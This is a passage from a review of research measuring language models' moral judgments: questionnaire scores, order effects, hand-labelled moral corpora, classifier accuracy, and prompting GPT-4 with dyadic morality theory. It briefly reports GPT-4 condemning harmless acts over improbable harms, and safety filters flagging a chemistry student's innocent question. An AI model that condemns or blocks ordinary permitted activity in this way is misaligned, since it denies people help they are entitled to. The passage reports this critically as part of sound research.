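| Moderate Americans | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 |
| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.35 | 4.97 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4.50 | 4.33 | 1.82 | 2.33 | 0.83 |
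| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The average model scores well above moderate Americans on care and fairness, but only slightly below them on the binding foundations. American liberals differ from moderates mainly on the binding foundations, so calling the average model liberal on this evidence is somewhat misleading, though the label suits GPT-4.1.

The table also gives mixed support for the claim that more capable models give less weight to the binding foundations. GPT-4.1 scores far lower on all three than its smallest version, Nano, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scores higher on all three than the smaller Flash Lite.

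Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the strangest profile, scoring lower on care than on purity. Costa and colleagues don't explain this. Its scores are round numbers, which might mean that only a few of its answers were usable, but they might also reflect something real about the model. The profile isn't reliable enough to quote without checking it.

Not all models have low purity scores. Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian MFQ to six models that anyone can download, and compared their scores with those of 1,282 Norwegians on a scale from 6 to 36. Google's Gemma 4 scored about six points above the Norwegians on care and fairness and close to them on the binding foundations, much like the average model in the table. But the Chinese model Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on purity, compared with the Norwegian average of 20.0.

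### Answering in character

A model will also answer as somebody else if asked. Costa and colleagues had their 15 models answer the MFQ as each of 100 characters. One character raised the models' average purity score from 1.95 to 4.40 and their authority score from 2.55 to 4.58. Another lowered purity to 1.02. These differences are larger than those between most of the models, so a model's default profile is little guide to what it will do once a user gives it a role.

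Two measures summarise the results. Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a model's repeated answers to the same question while playing the same character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness of about 108, so its answers typically varied by less than a hundredth of a point. Grok 4 had a robustness of 3.3, so its answers typically varied by about 0.3 points. Susceptibility measures how much a model's answers differ between characters. It varied much less between models, from 0.66 to 1.04.

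Models from the same developer had similar robustness, whatever their size. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the training after a model has learned to predict text, and susceptibility mainly from the earlier stage. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't compare any model before and after the later training.

A model that answered 3 to every question would be perfectly robust, so robustness is not in itself a virtue. The measure also depends heavily on how much randomness the researcher allows, and it grows without limit as the randomness approaches zero.

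Andersen and Dichas tried to make models answer more like Norwegians by telling them to answer as an ordinary adult from a Norwegian survey panel. For three models, this reduced the distance between the model's profile and the Norwegian average by 44% to 77%. The researchers find this striking because the description of the adult contained no information about how Norwegians had answered. But it did include a "moderate" moral outlook. Gemma 4's answers had overemphasized care and fairness, so the word "moderate" alone could have brought them closer to the answers of people of almost any nationality.

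### Countries and languages

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) tested whether language models can reproduce moral differences between countries. He prompted six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer the MFQ-2 as someone from each of the 19 countries in Atari and colleagues' study, 50 times per country. He concludes that models understate moral diversity. In his plot, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's authority scores are similar across all the countries, and so are its loyalty scores, although people differ most between countries on authority, loyalty and purity.

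Münker wrongly lists the six dimensions of the MFQ-2 as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The questionnaire has no liberty scale, and it replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. His table of results uses the correct names, so the mistake is probably only in the text. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also wrongly says that the 36-item questionnaire added liberty.

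Two problems with his statistics are more serious. He reports an average distance of 4.79 between people and Mistral 7B answering as an Egyptian. Two scores on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be more than 4 apart, so his distance figures must measure something other than what he says. He also writes that models' answers for different countries were mostly statistically indistinguishable, but in his table that is true only of Mistral 7B. For the other five models, most of the items he could test differed significantly between countries.

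The conclusion about flattening may still be right, though the plot is better evidence for it than the tests are. With 50 answers per country, a difference can be statistically reliable but much smaller than the difference between real Egyptians and real Irish people.

Meltem Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to models in eight languages for *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) and found that their profiles also changed with the language of the questionnaire. Some models followed Western or English-speaking norms more closely than others. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports something similar for the MFQ in six languages. Care scores were fairly high in most of them, while scores on the other foundations varied much more.

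A model might answer differently in Arabic because the Arabic texts it was trained on express different values, because the translated items are harsher or milder than the originals, or because it misinterprets them. Differences in translation are already a problem when psychologists compare people. Aksoy describes an earlier study in five languages in which models had trouble with negation and long sentences, especially outside English. One of the MFQ's purity items says that people should *not* do disgusting things, even if *no one* is harmed, so a model that mishandles the negations could get the wrong purity score. *One Model, Many Morals* sensibly treats its MFQ results as a supplementary check and relies mainly on models' decisions in moral cases.

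### Flat answers and the order of the options

A model can get a humanlike score even if its answers don't depend on the questions. On the Norwegian MFQ, a program that picked numbers from 1 to 6 at random would average 3.5 per item, or 21 per foundation. This is close to the Norwegian averages for loyalty (21.6), authority (22.0) and purity (20.0).

Andersen and Dichas found models that came close to this. They accepted a model only if it was at least as likely to pass the questionnaire's two checks for careless respondents as the people in the sample, 92.2% of whom passed. Three of the six models, including both that specialise in Norwegian, failed by a wide margin, yet their average scores were near the human averages on every foundation. Earlier studies that used only averages may well have counted such models as well aligned with people.

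The researchers then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement and 6 the weakest. Qwen3-8B's chance of passing fell from 99% to about 30%, which suggests that it had been responding more to the position of the numbers than to their meaning. When it answered as a Norwegian survey respondent, its chance of passing with the reversed scale rose to about 98%. Gemma 4 passed with both scales, but its scores changed. Its distance from the Norwegian average fell from 5.42 to 2.80 on the researchers' measure, which gives less weight to gaps where Norwegians themselves vary more.

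In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order more thoroughly, on newer models. They showed GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 pairs of vignettes and asked which was morally worse. The vignettes came in six blocks of seven. Each block had two vignettes for care, one physical and one emotional, and one for each of the other foundations, including liberty. Each model judged all 21 pairs in every block twice, once in each order, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

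The researchers tested whether any ranking could have produced a model's choices. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege worse than cruelty, no ranking fits all three choices. Since the models gave probabilities, the researchers first counted a preference whenever a model favoured one option at least half the time. By this lenient standard, 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking. When the threshold was raised to 90%, only 8 sets did, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested whether a model might be drawing on several rankings, but only 13 sets were consistent with that.

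Swapping the order of the two vignettes in each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's blocks, running over a squirrel on purpose ranked as the worst act in the original order, followed by eating a pizza off a corpse in a morgue. With the order reversed, these became the two least bad acts, and a man's canceling a blind date as soon as he sees the woman became the worst of the seven.

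Averaging hides this variation. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over blocks and orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical cruelty as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment had also ranked cruelty worst and disloyalty least bad. But GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok had not produced their averaged rankings in any single set.

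The researchers point out another problem with the ranking. In every block, people had rated the physical care vignette as more wrong than the loyalty vignette. In one block, for example, they gave 2.9 to a man whipping his pony and 1.8 to a coach celebrating with the team that had just beaten his own. A model that ranks the coach last may have no view about loyalty in general. Kirgis's method is better here because he compared each rating with the human rating of the same vignette.

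It's unclear how much the order effects undermine his results. If a model favours high numbers or the last option, its ratings should shift on every foundation. Such a bias wouldn't easily explain why it rates cruelty as worse than people do and disloyalty as less bad, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single model's score. Wasson and colleagues also had to read the probabilities before the models did any reasoning, and models that reason first might be more consistent. People's moral judgments show order effects too, though nobody has established whether theirs or the models' are larger.

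Others are more pessimistic. Wasson and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who found that models' survey answers became close to uniform once they corrected for the order and labelling of the options. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff called models' apparent psychological profiles "largely a measurement artifact" in the title of their 2026 paper.

### Items a model may have seen before

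The MFQ is on the internet and the MFV were published in 2015, so models' training data probably includes many of the items, along with discussions of what they measure and how people answer them. A model may reproduce an answer from that data instead of judging the act.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared human and model ratings of 30 moral scenarios, including some from the MFV, before and after small changes in wording that altered their meaning. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him. In another, someone always pays off debts before buying things for himself. People rated this 2.56 on average, with higher numbers for more moral acts. When he instead paid off debts before buying food for his children, their average rating fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions 3.70 and 3.81.

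The model's ratings did not reflect a difference that people noticed, but memory may not be the reason. The model could have based its ratings on the general resemblance between the sentences, without having seen either before. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Whether or not memory is the reason, a researcher using the chicken sentence should change a detail that matters to people and check whether the model's rating changes before treating it as a judgment.

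### Whether the human structure reappears

Psychologists take a person's purity score to measure a single underlying concern because people's answers to the purity items are correlated. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg warn in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) that the same inference may fail for language models. A model that completes the questionnaire will always get a purity score, even if no such concern underlies its answers.

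According to Wasson and colleagues, several studies have found that models' answers to questionnaires about traits and values don't form the groups that the theories predict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites Abdurahman and colleagues (2024) as finding that models' answers vary too little and that their scores relate only weakly to other measures. Researchers dispute whether even people's answers fit the MFQ's structure, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect fit from a model.

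Testing whether the human correlations between items reappear in a model is hard, because factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another. Asking one model the same questions a thousand times doesn't provide them. If each item is asked in its own conversation, the random variation in a model's answer about chastity is unrelated to the random variation in its answer about disgust. Andersen and Dichas therefore say that their method can't test for the human correlations. It can show that a model's average answers resemble people's, which is a much weaker result.

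One alternative is to treat each model as a respondent, as Kirgis did. But a psychologist would want hundreds of respondents for 116 vignettes, and 21 models from six developers are more like six groups of related respondents than 21 independent ones.

Another option is to treat each character that a model plays as a respondent. Researchers could run this analysis on the answers that Costa and colleagues collected, and the factors found in human answers might well appear. A model trained on a lot of text about conservative Christians should have learned that they tend to value both chastity and obedience, and will answer accordingly when it plays one. That result would show that the model has learned how people's moral opinions correlate, but not that its own ratings, when it isn't playing anyone, depend on separate concerns for purity and authority.

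Andersen and Dichas also tried to change a model's score on one foundation at a time by altering its internal activity. They took the difference between the activity produced by a sentence about loyalty and that produced by a sentence about betrayal, and added it while the model answered the MFQ. Gemma 4's loyalty score rose by 5.7 points, but its purity score rose by 5.9 and its authority score by 8.4. This could mean that the binding foundations are connected inside the model, or equally that the method was crude. The researchers used a single pair of sentences and one layer of the network, and in two other models the same change made the scores for all five foundations almost identical.

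*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to models, says that studies which only administer a scale and report the scores have limited scientific value. It recommends also checking whether the scores stay the same when the prompt changes and whether a concept such as morality means the same thing for a model as for a person. Most of the studies that gave models the foundations questionnaires did the first check in some form, but hardly any did the second.

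## Text collections labelled by moral foundation

In the foundations questionnaires, people rate statements that psychologists wrote. Researchers also use MFT to sort what people write on their own, such as tweets and Reddit comments, by the foundation each text appeals to. They use the sorted texts to study political argument, train programs to sort more texts, and test whether language models recognise moral language. Each label describes what the writer seems to be concerned about, but not how wrong the writer thinks something is, or why.

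In an invented post, a woman writes, "My best friend betrayed me by telling everyone my secret, and I cried for a week." She accuses her friend of disloyalty and describes the distress it caused, so both a loyalty label and a care label seem reasonable, but whether the post gets both depends on the labelling method.

### Counting words

Graham, Haidt and Nosek compared liberal and conservative sermons in 2009 using their Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists words for the virtue and vice sides of each foundation. A program counts how many of the words occur in a text. A post containing "betray" and "cried" would score on loyalty, because "betray" is a typical loyalty word. "Cried" isn't a moral word in itself, and if the dictionary leaves it out, the post gets no care score. It probably would get one if the writer had said that her friend hurt her.

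Jeremy Frimer and colleagues later published an updated list. In 2021 Frederic Hopp and colleagues released an extended dictionary based on passages that readers had marked in news articles. It gives each word a probability for each foundation, so a word can belong partly to several.

Dictionaries are quick to use and easy to inspect, but they ignore context. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "fairly", which can describe how to treat people or just mean "somewhat". A football fan who promises to support his team whether it wins or loses every game is expressing loyalty without using any obvious loyalty word. The paper also describes a study that compared people's Facebook updates with their MFQ answers. People who scored higher on care, fairness and purity used more of the matching dictionary words. People who scored higher on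 loyalty and authority did not, so a count of loyalty words is poor evidence of how much someone cares about loyalty.

### Labels from trained readers

In 2020 Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues released the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, a collection of 35,108 hand-labelled tweets. The tweets cover seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US election. At least three annotators read each tweet and either marked it as non-moral or chose one or more of ten labels, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations. The post about the friend could get both "betrayal" and "harm", since harm in this scheme includes hurting someone emotionally.

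The 13 annotators were undergraduates who went through repeated training sessions. The researchers asked them to be consistent, but not to ignore their own judgment just to agree. Ten of the 13 called themselves at least slightly liberal. On the MFQ, they averaged 3.67 out of 5 for care but only 1.46 for purity, where moderate Americans averaged 2.10. They may have missed purity concerns that a devout reader would have noticed, although people can recognise concerns they don't share.

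Hoover and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table shows the values for two topics.

| Label (virtue / vice) | Black Lives Matter | 2016 election |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Fairness / cheating | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.41 |
| Loyalty / betrayal | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.17 |
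| Authority / subversion | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.23 |
| Purity / degradation | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.22 |

Agreement on purity was poor for both topics. Agreement on loyalty depended heavily on the topic, perhaps because Black Lives Matter tweets often explicitly call for solidarity.

Hoover and colleagues describe agreement as reasonably high once they adjust for how rare the labels are, which is too generous. Their adjusted score for a label is 2p − 1, where p is the share of cases in which annotators agree. Purity in the Black Lives Matter tweets scores 0.91, which means annotators agreed in about 95.5% of cases. But only about 2% of those tweets have a purity label by majority vote, so annotators could reach this figure almost entirely by agreeing that purity was absent. Kappa understates agreement on rare labels, but it's the better guide to whether people recognise purity when it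 is present.

Trager and colleagues' Reddit corpus has 16,123 comments from 12 forums on American politics, French politics and everyday life. Its labels follow the newer version of MFT, which replaces fairness with equality and proportionality, and each label covers both virtue and vice. Annotators could also choose "thin morality" for comments whose writers called something good or bad without giving a more specific concern. They recorded whether the moral concern was explicit and how confident they were.

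The researchers trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept the five most reliable and committed. Most kappas, which measure agreement between annotators, were still low. By majority vote, 10,220 comments were non-moral, 2,032 had a care label, 598 a loyalty label and only 323 a purity label. Both teams also used a list of moral seed words to find promising texts, so the corpora contain more openly moral language than ordinary conversation does.

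### How a label gets lost

Most users of these corpora want one set of labels per text, so they need a rule for combining the annotators' answers. Under majority vote, they keep a label if at least half the annotators chose it. Suppose all annotators of the post about the friend choose betrayal, and two also choose harm. The harm label is kept if there are four annotators but dropped if there are five.

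*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, used a stricter rule. Posts often received several labels, but the researchers kept only the most significant ones. If they had kept only one for the post about the friend, it would presumably have been loyalty, and the labels would not have reflected the week of crying. A model trained on many such examples would learn to treat betrayal and harm as alternatives. A psychologist who analysed the labels would find that loyalty and care never occur together, but only because the rule prevented it.

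A new label set can also remove the harm label from a text whose words haven't changed. One tweet in the Twitter corpus calls the slogan "All Lives Matter" a way to dismiss oppression and inequality. Its original labels were harm and cheating. Trager and colleagues use it to illustrate their newer scheme, where its only label is inequality.

### Labels on rules of thumb

Other datasets label short moral rules by foundation. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Maxwell Forbes and colleagues paid people to read brief descriptions of everyday situations and write rules of thumb about them. They collected about 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations. Annotators then labelled the rules for several features, including the foundations involved, how much social pressure people feel to follow the rule, and whether the action is legal.

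The Moral Integrity Corpus (2022), by Caleb Ziems and colleagues, contains about 38,000 pairs of a prompt and a chatbot's reply. It also includes 99,000 rules, labelled by moral foundation, that explain why a reply might seem acceptable or objectionable.

For the post about the friend, someone might write the rule "You shouldn't share a friend's secrets", which captures the disloyalty but omits the crying. Annotators who see only the rule have to imagine the distress before they can add a care label. TDM predicts that many will imagine it, but whether they also choose the label depends on how they understand their instructions.

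Developers can train a model on these labels to write rules for new situations or to predict which foundations a rule involves. Forbes and colleagues did both, and Delphi, the model that Fraser and colleagues later tested with the MFQ, learned partly from their collection. Developers can also use the labels to evaluate a chatbot, either by asking it to label the same texts and comparing the results or by running a trained classifier over the chatbot's replies. The classifier's scores include its own mistakes and the habits of the annotators it learned from. Researchers have also used the Reddit corpus to test probes of models' internal activity.

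### How well models recover the labels

Researchers usually score a classifier with a measure called F1. Precision (P) is the share of the texts it labels as purity that really have the purity label, and recall (R) is the share of the texts with the purity label that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Hoover and colleagues' best model in 2020 had an F1 score of about 0.41 on purity. It found 28% of the purity tweets and was right 80% of the time when it chose purity, which gives 2 × 0.28 × 0.80 / (0.28 + 0.80). Classifiers that used word counts from the two versions of the dictionary scored 0.30 and 0.33.

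Since then, researchers have commonly either fine-tuned a fairly small language model on thousands of labelled texts or prompted a general-purpose model with a description of the task. In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) asked a version of GPT-3 whether a Reddit comment had moral content and, if so, which foundations it reflected. A much smaller model did about as well by estimating whether each comment implied a sentence such as "This text conveys the moral values of loyalty".

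*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compares the two approaches on both corpora. The researchers fine-tuned a model called DeBERTa and prompted several models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows F1 on the tweets. The last column shows the results with a longer prompt that the researchers wrote to improve them.

| | DeBERTa trained on tweets | DeBERTa trained on Reddit | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, longer prompt |
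|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The fine-tuned classifier performed clearly best when trained on tweets from the same corpus. Most of the prompted models' errors were omitted labels. With the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 25% of the tweets labelled for care, but 68% of those labelled for loyalty and 65% of those labelled for purity. GPT-4o-mini missed 88% of the loyalty tweets.

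Skórski and Landowska conclude that language models have "fundamental limitations" in moral reasoning, which is a stronger claim than their results support. When DeBERTa was trained on Reddit instead, it did only slightly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the longer prompt on four of the foundations, and worse on fairness. Much of its advantage therefore came from learning how the annotators of the test corpus used the labels. Its lead also mostly shrank or vanished when it was tested on Reddit after training on the other corpus.

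The researchers also counted a label as correct if even one annotator had chosen it. If only one of three annotators marks the post about the friend as harm, a model that answers "loyalty" agrees with the two who did not mark harm, but it still misses a label under this rule. DeBERTa could learn the rule from its training examples. The longer prompt encouraged models to give more labels. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7's miss rate for loyalty fell from 71% to 44%, but its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 27%.

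The rule can't explain the whole gap, because Trager and colleagues used majority vote and also found that fine-tuned classifiers did better than prompted models. Their best fine-tuned classifier scored 0.62 on care and 0.51 on purity, while their best prompted models scored 0.44 and 0.21. But both prompted models were small, with about 8 billion parameters each. The strongest models of 2026 may well do better than any model in either study.

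### Who chose the label

Another way to handle disagreement is to predict each annotator's labels. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan did this with the Twitter corpus in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026). They compared an ordinary fine-tuned classifier with one that also had separate trainable parameters for each annotator. They count 23 annotators in the data, while Hoover and colleagues report 13. They average F1 over virtue, vice and absence, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.

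Giving the classifier the annotator's identity raised its average score from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. The improvement was largest for purity, from 56.3 to 72.9, and authority, from 57.3 to 71.3, but only about 5 points for fairness. Even a simple version, which learned only how often each annotator used each label, raised the purity score by 6 points. The full version did worse than the ordinary classifier at predicting the annotators' combined label, so a high score on combined labels doesn't show that a model can predict how any one person would label a tweet.

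Ren and colleagues interpret the differences between annotators as differences in moral perspective. This may be partly right, since purity and authority are also the foundations that people endorse most unevenly. But the researchers had no information about the annotators' politics or moral values. An annotator who often chooses purity may care about it more, or may just understand the word more broadly.

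### What a label shows about the theories

The coding guide for the Reddit corpus includes an example tweet that calls it "absolutely disgusting" how retailers exploit a storm to sell their goods. The guide labels the tweet as purity because the writer expresses disgust. But the complaint is about people taking advantage of storm victims, and the same guide lists "exploit" as a typical care word. A classifier trained to label such tweets as purity may be detecting the use of "disgusting" to express anger.

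Even perfect labels wouldn't show that purity has its own mental mechanism, because under TDM people can still sort moral talk by subject, much as they sort music by genre. Weak agreement between annotators doesn't refute MFT either, because tweets are short and their meaning is often unclear.

The corpora could be more useful for measuring how often people mention harm when they talk about loyalty, authority or purity. Both teams say that moral concerns regularly occur together, but their tables give totals only for single labels, not for pairs. The totals do set some limits. Excluding those classed as non-moral, there were about 3,670 Black Lives Matter tweets, with roughly 1.2 moral labels each. At most 37% of them had a care or harm label. For Reddit, the maximum is 34%. The relationship advice forum had the highest shares of both care labels (31% of comments) and loyalty labels (7%).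 We'd expect this if people there often describe betrayals that hurt them, but we can't tell from the totals whether the two labels were applied to the same comments.

A pluralist could reasonably take these limits as evidence that most moral talk isn't openly about harm. They are weaker evidence about whether writers perceive harm, because annotators may give only a loyalty label to a writer who fears for his country, or only a purity label to one who fears for her soul. Annotators also label what a text expresses, so they may miss a victim the writer has in mind but doesn't mention.

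Annotators could help to settle this by also recording who or what, if anything, the writer of each text seems to think is being damaged. For the post about the friend, the obvious answer is the writer herself. The answer is less clear for Skórski and Landowska's example of a purity post, which says that marriage is sacred and needs protection from "secular corruption". TDM predicts that most readers will name a victim, such as children or society, while MFT is consistent with many of them answering that there is none.

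## Measuring models by harm or by a single wrongness score

Researchers can also ask a language model whether an act has a victim and how much harm it does, but they seldom do. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and write that evaluations focus mainly on whether a model's judgments match people's. Those judgments are usually about right and wrong rather than perceived harm, even when the researchers have a harm-based theory in mind.

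### Harm, wrongness and forbidden topics

Suppose a man promises his dying mother that he will keep her letters, then burns them after the funeral. We could score this act in three ways.

- **Perceived harm.** We ask how harmful the act seems, from 0 to 4. The answer depends on whether the rater thinks a dead woman can be hurt.
- **Wrongness.** We ask how wrong the act is, from 0 to 4. Someone might answer 3 because the mother suffers, because a promise is a promise, or because a son owes his mother loyalty.
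- **Prohibited harms.** We check whether the act is on a developer's list of things its model mustn't help with, such as making explosives or writing malware. Burning letters is on no such list, so it passes.

Only the harm rating measures what TDM describes. Testing the theory also requires wrongness ratings, because TDM is a claim about how harm and wrongness are related. A list of prohibited harms measures neither. For example, a filter based on such a list may flag a chemistry student who asks how dynamite works, even though nobody thinks she has done anything wrong.

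Varshney objects to such lists because developers can't foresee every harm. He proposes that a policy name the vulnerable patient instead, and that the AI work out who could suffer and whether the harm outweighs the benefit. This might make a better policy, but TDM is a descriptive theory and doesn't justify it. TDM also has no rule for weighing harms against benefits.

Two well-known tools, ETHICS and Delphi, have no basis in TDM, though they can look like harm measures. ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, has sections on justice, deontology (the ethics of duty) and utilitarianism (the ethics of maximising happiness). It also has a commonsense section of everyday scenarios written by crowd workers and labelled as wrong or acceptable. Delphi, a model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, gives short verdicts such as "It's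 okay". Many of the acts labelled wrong in ETHICS or by Delphi are harmful, so a model that detects harm will often produce the same labels. But we can't tell from a label of "wrong" whether the annotator saw a victim.

### Telling a model to reason with TDM

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) built on the theory of dyadic morality (TDM) in *Rethinking Machine Ethics*. They wrote that they knew of no dataset derived from the theory, so they put the theory into the models' instructions and tested the models' answers on datasets made for other purposes.

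Their TDM prompt had the model work through Schein and Gray's three elements in order: whether the scenario broke a cultural norm, who might feel bad about it, and what physical or mental harm it might do to any individual or to society. The model then answered 0 or 1 for whether the scenario was morally acceptable. Other prompts covered impartiality and desert (justice), duties (deontology), or how pleasant the result was for the person in the scenario (utilitarianism). A second version of the TDM prompt specified the perspective of an English-speaking community, to match the annotators.

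The researchers gave these prompts to GPT-4 in the second half of 2023. They used 1,000 cases from each of three sets: the normal and hard versions of the commonsense section of ETHICS and the *Social Chemistry 101* collection of everyday situations and rules. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 agreed with the annotators.

| Prompt | ETHICS, normal | ETHICS, hard | Social Chemistry | Average |
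|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 84.2 | 79.9 | 63.8 | 76.0 |
| TDM, general | 87.4 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| TDM, English-speaking | 94.2 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| Justice | 93.0 | 91.1 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| Deontology | 92.7 | 91.4 | 82.7 | 88.9 |
| Utilitarianism | 95.2 | 92.5 | 85.4 | 91.0 |

In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues call TDM the best-performing theory, with 86.8% accuracy. In their results, 86.8% is the TDM prompt's precision on Social Chemistry, the share of its "wrong" verdicts that the annotators agreed with. The utilitarian prompt had the best average accuracy, even though the better TDM prompt included a hint about the annotators' culture. TDM came first on Social Chemistry, but its lead over utilitarianism was four cases in 1,000.

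The TDM prompts led GPT-4 to call cases wrong more often than the other prompts did. With the general version, GPT-4 caught 98.5% of the cases that annotators had labelled wrong, averaged over the three sets, compared with 94.6% for the utilitarian prompt. It also condemned many more cases that annotators had accepted. Condemning too many cases lowers a prompt's score less when most of the cases are labelled wrong. The published scores imply that about 73% of the Social Chemistry sample and just under half of each ETHICS sample were labelled wrong, which may be why TDM compared best with the other theories on Social Chemistry.

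The accuracy scores aren't strong evidence about whether harm is the basis of moral judgment either. The utilitarian prompt also included a question about how an act affects someone, so a harm theorist could count its success as support for their view. The TDM prompt included questions about norms and bad feelings as well as harm, and the researchers didn't test these separately.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the general TDM prompt on the smallest Llama 2 model, whose average accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 70.4%. Both models are long out of date, and the researchers admit that the training data may have included the test cases, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest.

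### What the errors showed

The researchers sampled 200 cases from each set and examined those where GPT-4, using the general TDM prompt, disagreed with the annotators. They attributed 53% to 67% of the disagreements, depending on the set, to problems in the datasets. In some cases, annotators had treated a personal preference as a moral matter or taken one side of a debatable question. Other scenarios lacked necessary context. For example, it's hard to judge "I told Sally that Mike was just playing with her" without knowing whether it was true or why the speaker said it.

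These percentages may be generous to GPT-4, because Zhou and colleagues had a method to defend and decided themselves which labels were inappropriate. The sample of errors is also small, since 87% accuracy on 200 cases leaves only about 25. But the general complaint is fair. If annotators label a scenario without enough context, a model can lose points for detecting that context is missing.

The rest of the errors were GPT-4's. Sometimes it judged the wrong person, as when it was given "I failed the student because he skipped class" and discussed the student's behaviour instead of the teacher's. It also based judgments on unlikely harms, which accounted for 35% of the disagreements on the normal ETHICS cases. For example, it condemned someone for playing baseball in his grandmother's backyard because people might be irritated and something might get broken.

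The prompt is more to blame than TDM for the baseball verdict. It asked GPT-4 to list possible harms and then give a yes-or-no verdict, but in TDM harm is a matter of degree, and most people would rate a backyard ball game as almost harmless. Asking GPT-4 to rate how harmful the game seems on a scale would probably have avoided the mistake. The English-speaking version of the prompt didn't ask for degrees either, but it gave GPT-4 a sense of what is normal. GPT-4 had condemned someone for taking out a phone at a cash register when given the general version, but with the English-speaking version it pointed out that people do this all the time.

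### A correlation of 0.95

In 2023 Kurt Gray and three colleagues, including Dillion and Tandon, reported a much simpler test in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a short article that attracted a lot of attention. They took 464 scenarios from five published papers, including the one that introduced the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV). They showed GPT-3.5 another 16 scenarios as examples, then had it rate each of the 464 from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated 0.95 with the average human ratings. It also did better than Delphi, and checks found that memorised scenarios didn't explain the result.

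Their suggested explanation, which comes from TDM, is that a language model may easily detect an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. The study didn't test this, because GPT-3.5 gave only a single rating of morality and no rating of harm. It could have reached the same ratings by detecting victims or by learning which phrases people use about bad behaviour.

Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and also reported GPT-3.5's mistakes. It didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, though people did, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers attributed both mistakes to competing intuitions, such as loyalty and good sportsmanship. An MFT researcher would notice that both cases involve loyalty to one's own side.

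The main problem with the 0.95 correlation is that the scenarios ranged from saving someone from an oncoming car to serious wrongdoing, so a model could get a very high correlation just by telling good acts from bad ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, the 2025 study that reworded some of these scenarios, published average ratings for 30 of the originals. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated 0.99 with people's, but a program that gave every good act the same positive number and every bad act the same negative one would also reach 0.99. For only the 14 acts that people considered bad, GPT-4o-mini's correlation falls to about 0.56. Fourteen acts are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop matters because theories like TDM are mostly about why some bad acts seem worse than others.

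### The right order and the wrong level

A correlation also ignores how high or low the ratings are overall. If a model's rating always equals a + b × the human rating, the correlation is exactly 1 for any a and any positive b. The numbers in this table are invented and use a scale from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

| Act | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a colleague's milk without asking | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
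| Skipping a friend's birthday to watch television | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Reading a sister's diary | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Blaming an assistant for one's own mistake | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
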